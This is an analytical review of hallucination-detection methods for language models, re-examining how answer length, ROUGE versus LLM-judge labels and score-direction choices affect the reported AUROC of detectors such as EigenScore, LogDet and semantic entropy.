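An AUROC of 0.00 is as informative as one of 1.00, because it means that almost every altered response scored below almost every correct one. These figures are the best of 32 layers, so a figure of 0.00 means the ranking was reversed at every layer.

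Yeats and colleagues conclude that matrix entropy is sensitive to incoherence, while LogDet and the attention score respond to incompleteness. However, repeating a response also makes it longer, and cutting it off makes it shorter. The derivations above predict that as length increases, matrix entropy rises and the attention score falls, as does LogDet if later tokens add little. These predictions match the direction of all three scores under repetition, and of LogDet and the attention score under truncation. Matrix entropy fits less well under truncation, reversing as expected in math, more weakly in history and not at all in counting. The counting prompts contain the word sequence itself, so removing a few words at the end may change their total length too little to affect the score.

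The length explanation is inferred; Yeats and colleagues did not test it, and their edits change more than length. A repeated sentence gives the model an earlier copy to attend to, which could lower each token's attention to itself even at a fixed length. Repetition also makes hidden states nearly redundant, and the changing numbers add a contradiction. Repeating the response with the same number each time, or extending it with new, correct sentences, could help separate these effects.

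Some of their other results suggest that length is not the whole explanation. One edit inserted a word such as "probably" before the answer, which makes the response slightly longer. If only length mattered, LogDet should fall a little and its AUROC should be below 0.5, but the AUROC was 0.99 in math, 0.80 in history and 0.56 in counting. Another edit changed only the number, which hardly affects length, yet LogDet's AUROC reached 0.92 on the largest multiplication errors. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures somewhat, but is unlikely to explain values as high as 0.92 or 0.99.

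Another edit made the response restate a different question from the one in the prompt. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99 for LogDet and at least 0.98 for the attention score. Normally the response copies the question from the prompt, and copied tokens add little to what came before, but here there was no matching question to copy. The edit can also change the length, but LogDet rose in all three domains. I therefore think redundancy explains both scores better than length does. Long answers lower the scores when the extra words repeat or predictably extend the earlier text, which would also explain why LogDet correlates so weakly with length in ordinary answers.

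The three scores did much worse when Yeats and colleagues pooled the domains. For the smallest numerical errors, all three had an AUROC of about 0.55, because the typical score differed more between domains than between right and wrong answers. The researchers then compared each response with six copies, with the number shifted by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. They subtracted the copies' mean score from the response's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the copies' scores. This raised the AUROC to 0.96 for LogDet and matrix entropy and to 0.89 for the attention score.

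This step was meant to remove differences between domains, but it also removes nearly all the influence of length, since the copies are about as long as the original. The improvement is therefore good evidence that these scores contain information about correctness that length doesn't supply, at least for sums, dates and counts. The method requires knowing which token is the answer and how to vary it, which is much harder for a name or an explanation. It may also work unusually well on small numerical errors. When an answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, one of the six copies contains the correct number, so the comparison includes the right answer even if the detector can't identify which copy it is.

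## What happens to reported results when the labels are replaced

If length distorts both a detector's score and its labels, better labels should change the measured AUROC. The cleanest test replaces only the labels and keeps the same answers and scores. *The Illusion of Progress* ran this test on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) answered all of them. Each answer got one label from ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and another from the GPT-4o-mini judge. The prompts contained no passages, so the models had to answer from memory, which made SQuAD harder than the version Chen and colleagues used.

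### The same scores under two sets of labels

Each cell below gives the AUROC under ROUGE labels, then under the judge's labels, averaged over the three datasets.

| Detector | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.761 → 0.746 | 0.760 → 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.707 → 0.678 | 0.830 → 0.697 |
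| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.659 → 0.648 | 0.679 → 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.742 → 0.773 | 0.750 → 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.777 → 0.635 |

Sixteen of the twenty average AUROC scores fall when the labels are replaced. On Mistral's zero-shot answers, EigenScore drops by 16.1 points (a point is 0.01 of AUROC) and effective rank drops by 15.4. Semantic entropy changes least overall, but it still drops by 7.0 points on those answers.

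The new labels also reverse the order of EigenScore and semantic entropy. EigenScore has the higher average in all four columns under ROUGE labels, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, but semantic entropy leads in all four under the judge's labels, by 2.7 to 7.4 points. The paper reports a single run, and sampling error on one dataset is about a point, so the smaller leads mean little individually. But semantic entropy also scores higher in 11 of the 12 separate comparisons under the judge's labels, so its lead is probably not due to chance.

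Effective rank shows how ROUGE labels can mislead someone developing a detector. The researchers adapted it themselves, and it looked promising in their early ROUGE tests. Under ROUGE, it has the highest average of the five detectors for Llama's zero-shot answers and Mistral's few-shot answers, but under the judge it ranks fourth and second, respectively. This is reported in the appendix as a negative result.

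We can't infer from these figures how much the AUROCs in *INSIDE* would change under better labels, because *INSIDE* used older models and a ROUGE threshold of 0.5, and sampled answers less randomly. The LLaMA-7B answers it prints are mostly a few words long, so its tests may resemble the few-shot condition, where EigenScore lost 1.5 points with Llama and 6.6 with Mistral.

A different judge would probably give similar results. Kappa between GPT-4o-mini's labels and those of the larger GPT-4.1 was 0.883 on Natural Questions, 0.854 on SQuAD and 0.939 on TriviaQA. If 39% of answers are correct, a kappa of 0.883 means the two judges agree on about 94% of them. On TruthfulQA kappa was only 0.714, and the researchers dropped that dataset. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share some errors.

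### What the 45.9% refers to

*The Illusion of Progress* reports performance drops of "up to 45.9%" in its abstract. That figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's zero-shot answers to Natural Questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The fall is 26.8 points, which is 45.9% of the new value and 31.5% of the old one. A percentage drop is usually a share of the starting value, so most readers would think the fall was larger than it was.

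The paper isn't consistent about this. Its main tables divide by the judge's value, while its comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts divides by the ROUGE value. The average zero-shot drop for effective rank with Llama therefore appears as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another, although it is 12.7 points in both. (The comparison table also gives slightly different Mistral averages for perplexity and effective rank. The averages above follow from the results on each dataset.)

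Reporting changes in points avoids the denominator problem. It also suits AUROC better, because the useful range of AUROC starts at 0.5 and a percentage of the whole value has no clear meaning. In the headline case, perplexity fell from 35.2 points above chance to 8.4, a loss of about three quarters, so by that standard 45.9% understates the change.

The paper adds that the discrepancies are even larger when it measures performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Much of that is a side effect of the new labels, because a detector with no signal has a PR-AUC equal to the share of answers labelled as hallucinations. For Mistral's zero-shot answers to Natural Questions, that share is 92.2% under ROUGE and 61.0% under the judge, so the PR-AUC of a detector with no signal would drop by 51% by the paper's formula.

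EigenScore's PR-AUC on those answers fell from 0.957 under ROUGE to 0.698 under the judge. Its margin over the no-signal level rose from 3.5 points to 8.8, but the possible gain is much smaller under ROUGE, which counts 92.2% of the answers as hallucinations. EigenScore achieved 45% of the possible gain under ROUGE and 23% under the judge, so it did get worse, though the raw PR-AUC figures are a poor guide to how much.

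### Which end of the score counts as suspicious

To compute an AUROC, a tester must decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. Reversing that choice turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, even though nine of them, not counting the length baselines, lie between 0.50 and 0.52. If directions are fixed in advance, we would expect near-chance results on both sides of 0.5.

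The perplexity results are doubtful for a more specific reason. Detectors normally treat high perplexity as a sign of hallucination. With Mistral, however, perplexity falls as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.423), and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong. Answers with high perplexity should therefore tend to be labelled correct, which would put the AUROC below 0.5, but the reported values are 0.852 on Natural Questions and 0.843 on TriviaQA. Most likely, the calculation treated low perplexity as the sign of hallucination for these answers. The same doubt applies to length-normalised entropy, which for Mistral has a correlation of −0.753 with answer length and ROUGE AUROCs of 0.718 on Natural Questions and 0.734 on SQuAD. This is not proof, because the paper doesn't specify which answers the correlations come from.

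In the headline case, perplexity would then have scored 0.148 in the usual direction under ROUGE labels, and either 0.584 or 0.416 under the judge's labels, depending on whether the researchers chose the direction again for the new labels. ROUGE would have made perplexity look much worse than it was, rather than better.

The paper's PR-AUC of 0.664 for the same case is also suspect. With 92.2% of answers labelled as hallucinations, even the worst possible ranking would score higher. It would put all the correct answers first, so precision would start at zero, but it would then rise through the hallucinations and average about 0.78 over them. The calculation must therefore have treated correct answers as the positive class or contained some other error.

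*The Illusion of Progress* states no rule for choosing a score's direction. Neither its preprint page nor its page in the conference proceedings links to code, so outsiders can't easily check how the direction was chosen. The missing rule probably doesn't undermine the comparison of EigenScore with semantic entropy, because both scores rise with length in both models and have AUROCs well above 0.5 on every dataset.

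Choosing the direction from the labels would have a small effect on a detector with no signal. With a sampling error of 0.01, its AUROC would average about 0.508 instead of 0.5. The effect is much larger for a detector whose scores rise with hallucination on one dataset and fall with it on another, since its AUROC would be reported as above 0.5 on both. Someone using the detector on new questions would have no labels for choosing the direction.

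### LogDet with and without examples

With the judge's labels, LogDet's results depend heavily on whether the prompt includes examples. As before, each cell gives the result with ROUGE labels first, then with the judge's labels.

| Model and prompt | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.521 → 0.536 | 0.604 → 0.509 |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.562 → 0.518 | 0.843 → 0.606 |
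| Llama, few-shot | 0.729 → 0.690 | 0.659 → 0.636 | 0.590 → 0.618 |
| Mistral, few-shot | 0.737 → 0.663 | 0.687 → 0.631 | 0.612 → 0.630 |

With the judge's labels, LogDet is close to chance in five of the six zero-shot tests, with results between 0.508 and 0.536. A detector with no signal would average 0.508 or 0.509 in the tests where LogDet gets those results, if the researchers chose its direction from the labels. In the sixth test, Mistral on TriviaQA, LogDet reaches 0.606. With ROUGE labels, the same detector scores give 0.843, so a tester with only that result would consider LogDet a strong detector. Independent label errors could not produce 0.843, because ROUGE-L mislabels so many good answers in this test that such errors would limit even a perfect detector to 0.75.

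These zero-shot results are close to those Sriramanan and colleagues originally published, so LogDet's reported performance was already modest before anyone tested it with ROUGE labels.

With five examples in the prompt, LogDet's AUROC is between 0.618 and 0.690 on the judge's labels. Refusals could explain part of this for Llama, since the judge's labels count them as hallucinations. Suppose LogDet ranked every refusal above every correct answer and ranked all other wrong answers at random. Its AUROC would then be 0.5 + r/2, where r is the share of labelled hallucinations that are refusals. For Llama, r is about 0.27 on both Natural Questions and SQuAD, which gives 0.64. That would be enough to account for all of LogDet's result on SQuAD and most of its result on Natural Questions.

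Refusals can't explain the results for Mistral, which rarely refused. The same calculation gives at most 0.54 on any dataset, while LogDet scores at least 0.630. A more uniform answer format might help. Without examples, some answers are a single word and others a paragraph, which can change LogDet's value for reasons unrelated to truth. Length could also contribute. If the researchers chose the direction separately for each dataset, the few-shot results may not agree in direction.

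Mistral's zero-shot results on SQuAD look wrong for three detectors. Under the judge's labels, perplexity scores 0.500, effective rank 0.511 and LogDet 0.518. All three use a single answer, while the detectors that use ten samples score between 0.648 and 0.701. Effective rank is also near chance under ROUGE labels (0.518), although it reaches 0.925 on Natural Questions and 0.851 on TriviaQA. The SQuAD score is hard to explain, because effective rank has a correlation of 0.803 with answer length for Mistral, and ROUGE-L penalises longer answers on every dataset.

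A mismatch between scores and answers in that condition would explain all three results. The repetition experiment provides some indirect support for this, since its starting value of 0.842 on SQuAD may be the correct figure for perplexity. Excluding SQuAD would increase Mistral's average zero-shot drop from 16.7 to 24.2 points for perplexity and from 15.4 to 22.7 points for effective rank.

### Scores that rise under the judge

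Replacing the labels sometimes raises the AUROC. The paper reports 72 comparisons on individual datasets, if length-normalised entropy is counted as a sixth detector, and the AUROC is higher with the judge's labels in 20 of them. Seventeen of those are for Llama. On Llama's few-shot TriviaQA answers, all six detectors score higher with the judge's labels.

This is what we'd expect if label errors are mostly unrelated to the scores, because such errors move AUROC towards 0.5 and better labels reverse that. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.849 under the judge on those TriviaQA answers. The judge accepts at least 16% of the answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong, so errors unrelated to the scores should lower the AUROC to 0.79 or less. The reported AUROC under ROUGE-L is 0.800, just above that limit.

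For the same reason, an unchanged AUROC does not show that the labels are unbiased. On Llama's few-shot answers, perplexity has an average AUROC of 0.783 with ROUGE labels and 0.784 with the judge's labels. Independent labeling errors alone should have lowered the ROUGE figure, so some inflation probably offset the drop.

The examples in the prompt reduce the gap between the two sets of labels. Averaged over the five detectors in the first table, the drop shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.5 for Llama and from 13.7 to 7.9 for Mistral. The paper says few-shot prompts "consistently" give more reliable evaluations, but there are exceptions, such as length-normalised entropy with Mistral, where the drop grows from 4.6 points to 9.5.

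For both models, all six detectors also have higher average AUROCs when the judge labels the answers and the prompt includes examples. Better format matching can't easily explain this, because the judge accepts a correct answer in either format. The detectors may work better on answers that are similar in form, or Llama's refusals may be easy to recognise. The two prompts also produce different answers, so some of the change may come from which questions the models get right.

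### A wider comparison of methods and labels

*The Illusion of Progress* covers two models and two correctness functions. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods with seven correctness functions on four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) and four datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and SimpleQA). They asked the models for a brief but complete sentence, so the answers are closer to the wordy zero-shot answers than to the few-shot ones.

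Even with each method's AUROC averaged over all the models and datasets, the ranking changed with the correctness function, notably for sequence probability, perplexity and the supervised probes. The ranking was more stable across the three functions that agreed best with human raters (the LLM judge, AlignScore and strict ROUGE-L recall). The AUROCs still varied somewhat among those three, as they would if the remaining label errors were small and mostly unrelated to the detectors' scores. The three functions use different methods (a prompted language model, a trained consistency model and a word-matching rule), so they are unlikely to agree just because they make the same mistakes.

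This supports the general claim that word-overlap labels can change how detectors rank, but it doesn't replicate the results for particular hidden-state scores, because the eight methods did not include EigenScore, LogDet or effective rank. The evidence on how those scores change under better labels comes mainly from *The Illusion of Progress*, apart from the top-three counts by Ielanskyi and colleagues.

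### Probes can learn the errors in their labels

Supervised probes read hidden states and learn their scores from labels. Replacing the labels only in the test therefore leaves the probe with the errors it learned from the old ones. The other detectors don't have this problem. EigenScore, for example, gives an answer the same score whatever labels the tester uses.

The earlier example of 100 answers, where the faulty labels mark every long correct answer as wrong, shows how this affects a comparison between probes. Suppose one probe learns the faulty labels perfectly and another learns the true labels perfectly. Each gives a high score to every answer its labels mark as wrong and a low score to the rest.

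| Probe | AUROC on faulty labels | AUROC on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on faulty labels | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Trained on true labels | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Each probe outperforms the other when tested on the kind of labels it was trained on. The probe trained on faulty labels has learned to flag long correct answers, and its score rises when faulty test labels mark those answers as incorrect. Real probes never fit their labels this well. Santilli and colleagues trained probes on either ROUGE labels or a judge's labels, and the ranking changes they found are consistent with this effect but don't prove it.

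To recheck a published probe, a tester therefore has to both retrain and test it on better labels. The tester also has to use better labels to choose again any setting that was picked by its ROUGE result, such as the layer from which a detector reads hidden states. A new test with the original setting would show how well the published detector works, but it could underrate the method.

### Newer and larger models

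*OpenHalDet* extends judge-based testing to newer models and many more tasks. It compares 16 detectors, including EigenScore, on 17 datasets, with full results for four models from the Llama and Qwen families and selected tests at 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini again supplies the labels, but the benchmark excludes abstentions instead of counting them as hallucinations, which removes the problem that refusals cause for LogDet. It fixes the direction of every score in advance, so a higher value always means a higher risk.

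According to the summary of results in *OpenHalDet*, a detector's performance depends on the task and the model, and access to internal states raises the best achievable performance but doesn't guarantee robust gains. This fits the smaller study, where hidden-state scores had uneven results when the judge labeled the answers. But *OpenHalDet* doesn't also label the answers by ROUGE, so it can't show how much the older ROUGE labels inflate results on these models. Kulkarni and colleagues covered 37 models from five families, but they studied how well hallucination metrics match human judgments and didn't retest these detectors under new labels.

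The size of the effect on newer models is therefore hard to predict. ROUGE-L would penalise fewer long answers from a model that reliably gives short ones when asked, but it would mislabel more correct answers from a more accurate model that still writes full sentences. The second effect already appears in Mistral's zero-shot results on TriviaQA, where the judge accepts more answers than on the other datasets and at least half of ROUGE-L's "incorrect" labels are wrong.

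## How well answer length alone detects hallucinations

Several detectors stay well above chance under better labels, but they may still do no better than a word count. *The Illusion of Progress* tests this with three length baselines, computed on the same answers as its detectors. Len is the length of the labelled answer. Mean-Len is the average length of ten sampled answers to the same question, and Std-Len is the standard deviation of those lengths. For four samples of 2, 2, 3 and 9 words, Mean-Len is 4 and Std-Len is about 2.9.

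None of the three baselines uses the answer's words or the model's hidden states. Std-Len also picks up disagreement, though, because samples that give different answers usually differ in length. It therefore works partly like a crude version of EigenScore.

### Length under ROUGE labels

With ROUGE labels, Len is the best detector of Mistral's zero-shot hallucinations on all three datasets. Its AUROC is 0.934 on Natural Questions, 0.860 on SQuAD and 0.929 on TriviaQA, while the best scores from other detectors are 0.925, 0.803 and 0.851. Its TriviaQA score is also far above 0.75, the limit that independent label errors would impose. With the judge's labels, Len's AUROC falls to 0.634, 0.624 and 0.673.

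The table gives the averages over the three datasets, first with ROUGE labels and then with the judge's.

| Baseline | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Len | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.692 → 0.671 | 0.865 → 0.693 |
| Mean-Len | 0.780 → 0.680 | 0.864 → 0.645 | 0.731 → 0.721 | 0.821 → 0.713 |
| Std-Len | 0.711 → 0.675 | 0.556 → 0.530 | 0.755 → 0.751 | 0.634 → 0.610 |

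Len loses 26.4 points on Mistral's zero-shot answers, more than any of the detectors, which makes sense because it uses only answer length. About a third of its margin over chance remains.

Whether Len or Mean-Len performs better also depends on the labels. For Mistral, Len beats Mean-Len in all six tests under ROUGE. Under the judge, Mean-Len beats Len in 11 of the 12 tests across both models. ROUGE-L penalises the length of the labelled answer, so that answer's length predicts ROUGE's mistakes better than the average length of other samples does. Without those mistakes, Mean-Len is the better predictor.

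### Length against the detectors under the judge

A fair comparison gives the detector and the length baseline the same number of answers. Effective rank, LogDet and perplexity use one answer, so the table compares them with Len. EigenScore and semantic entropy use ten, so the table compares them with whichever length baseline has the highest average in that column. Each cell shows the detector's AUROC minus the baseline's, in points, under the judge's labels.

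| Detector | Compared with | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | best baseline | +8.0 | +6.7 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| EigenScore | best baseline | +0.6 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Effective rank | Len | −0.5 | −3.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| LogDet | Len | −12.3 | −10.0 | −2.3 | −5.2 |
| Perplexity | Len | +8.2 | −7.4 | +11.3 | −5.8 |

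Semantic entropy is the only detector that consistently beats the length baselines. On individual datasets, it beats all three in 10 of 12 tests, ties with Mean-Len in one and loses to Mean-Len in one. Semantic entropy's real lead is probably somewhat larger, because picking the best of three baselines after seeing the results slightly favours length.

EigenScore performs about as well as the best length baseline, and effective rank performs about as well as Len. The one larger gap for effective rank, on Mistral's zero-shot answers, comes from the suspicious SQuAD result. Without SQuAD, effective rank would lead by 0.8 points. Both scores correlate strongly with length, so their similar performance isn't surprising. But two scores with the same AUROC can flag different answers, so these averages don't show whether EigenScore detects hallucinations that a word count misses.

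LogDet has a lower average than Len for both models and both prompts. It beats Len in only one of the 12 individual tests, by 0.4 points. LogDet correlates only weakly with length, so it measures something else, which is less useful than length for detecting hallucinations in these tests.

The paper's introduction claims that length heuristics "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy. They do rival semantic entropy when the prompt includes examples (few-shot), but the claim somewhat overstates their performance without examples, and they exceed semantic entropy in only one of 12 tests. The main text prints only the few-shot comparison, where length comes closest to semantic entropy, and omits LogDet from it. The paper also describes Std-Len as particularly effective, which is true for Llama, but on Mistral it is the weakest of the three baselines.

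### Competitive in one study, last in another

By contrast, Santilli and colleagues found that the token-count and character-count baselines did well under word-overlap and embedding-based labels but ranked last under the LLM judge.

To put the two studies on one scale, we can convert an AUROC into a rank correlation between length and the label. If a share c of answers is correct and few answers tie in length, the correlation is about

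3.46 × √(c(1 − c)) × (AUROC − 0.5).

For Mistral's zero-shot answers to Natural Questions, c is 0.39 and Len's AUROC is 0.634, so the correlation is about 0.23. Santilli and colleagues found no correlation between length and the judge's labels, which corresponds to an AUROC near 0.5, so the two results differ, though not enormously.

Part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from which methods they compared with length. Length looks competitive in *The Illusion of Progress* largely because it matches EigenScore and effective rank and beats LogDet, none of which Santilli and colleagues tested. Both studies tested perplexity and semantic entropy. Against those two alone, Len also ranks last for Llama with either prompt. For Mistral it beats perplexity, whose figures are in doubt for other reasons.

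Both studies used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, so the model alone can't explain the rest, although Santilli and colleagues averaged its results with those of three other models. If longer answers are more often wrong for some models and datasets and less often wrong for others, a baseline with a fixed direction will average near 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* reports no length result below 0.5, which could mean that the relationship between length and error has the same direction in every test or that the researchers chose the direction separately for each test.

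The prompts also differed. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", while Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence. Suppose the question is which country the United States won independence from. Under the first prompt, a model that knows the answer might write only "Britain", while one that is unsure might write a sentence with some background. Under the second prompt, the model writes a sentence either way, and "The United States won independence from France" has as many words as the correct answer. Most of the remaining variation in length then comes from how many words it takes to restate the question.

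This explanation also fits the few-shot results. The five examples all have very short answers, so a long answer departs from the pattern they set, and Len's average rises from 0.644 to 0.693 for Mistral and from 0.643 to 0.671 for Llama. But neither study ran the obvious test of using both prompts on the same model with the same judge.

The judges also differ, and GPT-4o-mini's errors might depend on length. In the human study of 200 Mistral answers, it flagged 24 of the 130 answers that people accepted. If length were unrelated to truth and those 24 were the longest correct answers, Len would have an AUROC of about 0.70 under the judge's labels, which is higher than its actual AUROC. But that assumption is extreme, the sample is full of disputed answers, and the judge's prompt includes an example that accepts a long correct answer, so I doubt that length-dependent errors explain much of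 the result. Still, Santilli and colleagues checked their own judge for a trend with length, and *The Illusion of Progress* has no such check for GPT-4o-mini. Human labels on randomly chosen brief answers would settle the question.

### Do refusals explain it?

Refusals could also help explain why the two studies disagree. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, and they tend to be long. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" has nine words, while a normal few-shot answer has one or two. When the prompt asks for a one-sentence answer, a refusal would hardly stand out by length.

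We can work out how much refusals could contribute at most. Let r be the share of refusals among the answers labelled as hallucinations, and A the AUROC of Len. Even if every refusal is longer than every correct answer, the AUROC on the other answers must be at least

(A − r) / (1 − r).

For the few-shot answers this gives:

| Model and dataset | Refusals | Share of labelled hallucinations | AUROC of Len | Minimum without refusals |
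|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 692 | 27% | 0.686 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 924 | 27% | 0.687 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 95 | 8% | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 117 | 5% | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 230 | 7% | 0.685 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 11 | 1% | 0.729 | 0.73 |

Refusals could account for nearly two thirds of Len's margin over chance for Llama on Natural Questions and SQuAD, but they hardly matter for Mistral. Length works best on TriviaQA, where Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

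*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) later compared a plain token count with 46 detectors on answers from Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models. One of its four datasets, PreciseWikiQA, has short questions that the models must answer from memory, and a Llama-3.1-70B judge labeled the answers. After the researchers removed every abstention, the token count still had an average AUROC of 0.61, the same as EigenScore, while semantic entropy had 0.68.

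So refusals inflate some of the length results for Llama, but they don't create the effect.

### More claims, more chances to be wrong

Length can also predict hallucination because a longer answer has more places for an error, as with the FAVA passages. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, and one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, then an answer with n claims is a hallucination with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for 5 claims and 64% for 20.

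If every claim is equally reliable, and half the answers have 5 claims and half have 20, length alone has an AUROC of 0.71. The longer answers are more likely to contain an error, so someone who needs a document with no errors could use length as a signal. But length does not measure the model's knowledge of the topic, since the claims in long answers are as reliable as those in short ones. Splitting each long answer into four short ones would remove the signal without changing any claim.

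In RAGTruth, a single unsupported span is enough for the whole response to be labelled a hallucination. On this dataset, Agnimo and colleagues found that token count detected hallucinations as well as the best of their 46 detectors. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. On LongWiki, the models write long encyclopaedic answers. The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that don't exist, so the only correct response is to say that they don't exist.

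| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The attention score's results are within 0.03 of the token count's on all four datasets. The original definition averages the log-attention, whereas this study reverses the sign and sums the negative log-attention over all tokens, including those of the prompt. Each extra token can only increase that sum, so the score partly tracks the token count by construction.

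For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the token count scored 0.75, higher than every detector. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. A constant error rate per word would produce that rise if the longest responses were about six times as long as the shortest. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, so length may partly indicate a response's task. Within each fifth, the token count was close to chance (0.54 to 0.57 on average), as expected when the responses are so similar in length.

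Token count did not predict which answers were labeled as errors on LongWiki, probably because the label depends partly on how many supported claims an answer contains. The label combines precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with a recall term, the number of supported claims divided by 32 and capped at 1. An answer counts as an error if the harmonic mean of the two is below 0.5. If half of the claims are supported, an answer with 10 claims scores 0.24 and counts as an error, while one with 40 claims scores 0.56 and passes, although it contains four times as many unsupported claims. The recall term therefore favors long answers, but long answers also usually contain more errors, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

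The number of claims doesn't explain the trivia results well, though. The judge there compares the answer with a single reference fact, and nothing in its prompt calls for failing an answer over an extra false detail. A twelve-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* makes several claims, but its label depends only on the date.

### Length in chest X-ray reports

The highest figures for detecting hallucinations by length alone come from medical imaging. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) had six vision-language models interpret 856 chest X-rays. In three separate queries per image, each model was asked to describe all findings, answer yes or no about one named finding, and give a differential diagnosis. A keyword matcher compared the 15,408 outputs with labels for 12 findings and counted any fabricated or omitted finding as a hallucination. The matcher had an F1 of 0.959 against 250 outputs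 that two of the researchers had annotated by hand.

Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782. A logistic model that used only length reached 0.843, and adding the model's stated confidence, the query type and the image complexity raised that to 0.858. Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk, and suggest using a character count to trigger human review.

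The 0.843 is puzzling because a logistic model with length as its only term ranks answers by length (or in reverse), so its AUROC should also be 0.782. Perhaps the models were fitted only to outputs with a readable confidence statement, or the length model had extra terms that let the predicted risk fall and then rise with length. The second explanation would fit the data, because the shortest fifth of outputs had a higher hallucination rate than the next fifth (59.1% against 34.6%).

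A more important problem is that the type of query affects both answer length and how often models hallucinate. Yes-or-no queries got short answers, and for five of the six models, 21% to 34% of those answers contained a hallucination. Diagnosis queries got long answers from the five models that generate text, and at least 96.5% of those answers contained a hallucination. When Wang and Li calculated the AUROC separately for each query type, it was 0.789 for diagnosis, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no queries.

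They attribute the 0.449 to the narrow range of lengths among short answers. A narrow range would explain a value near 0.5, but 0.449 is clearly below 0.5 given that there were over 5,000 answers. Differences between the models may explain the low value. Qwen2-VL gave some of the shortest yes-or-no answers (207 characters on average) and was wrong 65% of the time, while LLaVA-NeXT gave the longest (396 characters) and was wrong 21% of the time.

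Differences between models could also account for most of the 0.789 AUROC. BiomedCLIP matches the image to a list of findings instead of generating text. Its outputs for the diagnosis query average 128 characters, while those of the other five models average at least 1,399. It also supplies about 179 of the 265 clean outputs for that query. If length only separated BiomedCLIP's outputs from the rest, length would still have an AUROC of 0.77.

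The same arithmetic applies to the results for single models, which go as high as 0.908 for InternVL2. If length only separated InternVL2's yes-or-no answers from its other answers, it would reach 0.90. A hospital would want to know whether, for one model and one kind of request, a longer report is more likely to be wrong. Wang and Li control for the model or for the query, but not for both at once, so their figures mostly don't show this. Their best cut-off, 745 characters, would flag most of the diagnoses and descriptions and few of the yes-or-no answers.

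### Why false answers might be longer

*The Illusion of Progress* suggests, but doesn't test, two reasons why a false answer would be longer. In elaboration, a model that has said something false adds context to keep the text coherent. In snowballing, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2023, a model commits to an early mistake and then makes more mistakes to support it.

Both explanations are plausible for long answers. I find them less convincing for trivia questions, because they depend on the answer having enough text. With five examples in the prompt, many answers should be only a few words long, yet length predicts errors better than it does without examples.

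Mean-Len, the average length of ten other samples, predicts whether the labelled answer is wrong at least as well as that answer's own length in nearly every test. Elaboration and snowballing also don't easily explain this result, because they happen inside one answer, after the mistake, and so should make that answer's own length the best predictor. The result suggests that much of the effect comes from the question. Obscure questions might draw longer answers, and so might questions that ask for a reason or a description and are harder to get right. An unsure model might also add qualifications in every sample. But averaging ten lengths also reduces noise, so Mean-Len could predict errors better even if the cause lay within each answer.

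Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect samples for the same question would help separate these possibilities. If the incorrect samples are longer, something about being wrong makes the model write more; otherwise, the difference in length comes from the questions.

The paper also cites HaluEval, where hallucinated answers are longer too, as evidence of "a fundamental relationship between verbosity and hallucination". But ChatGPT was instructed to write those hallucinations, and their length reflects how it responded to that instruction. A model may behave quite differently when it makes a mistake without being told to. On MedHallu, hallucinated answers are shorter.

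In reasoning models, question difficulty is a natural explanation for the link between length and wrong answers, since harder problems usually take more steps and are more likely to end in a wrong answer. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the length of the reasoning trace alone detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.686, within about 0.01 of two purpose-built detectors. When length is controlled for, this baseline drops to 0.524, and several established detectors also score lower.

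## How to separate a detector's signal from length and other surface cues

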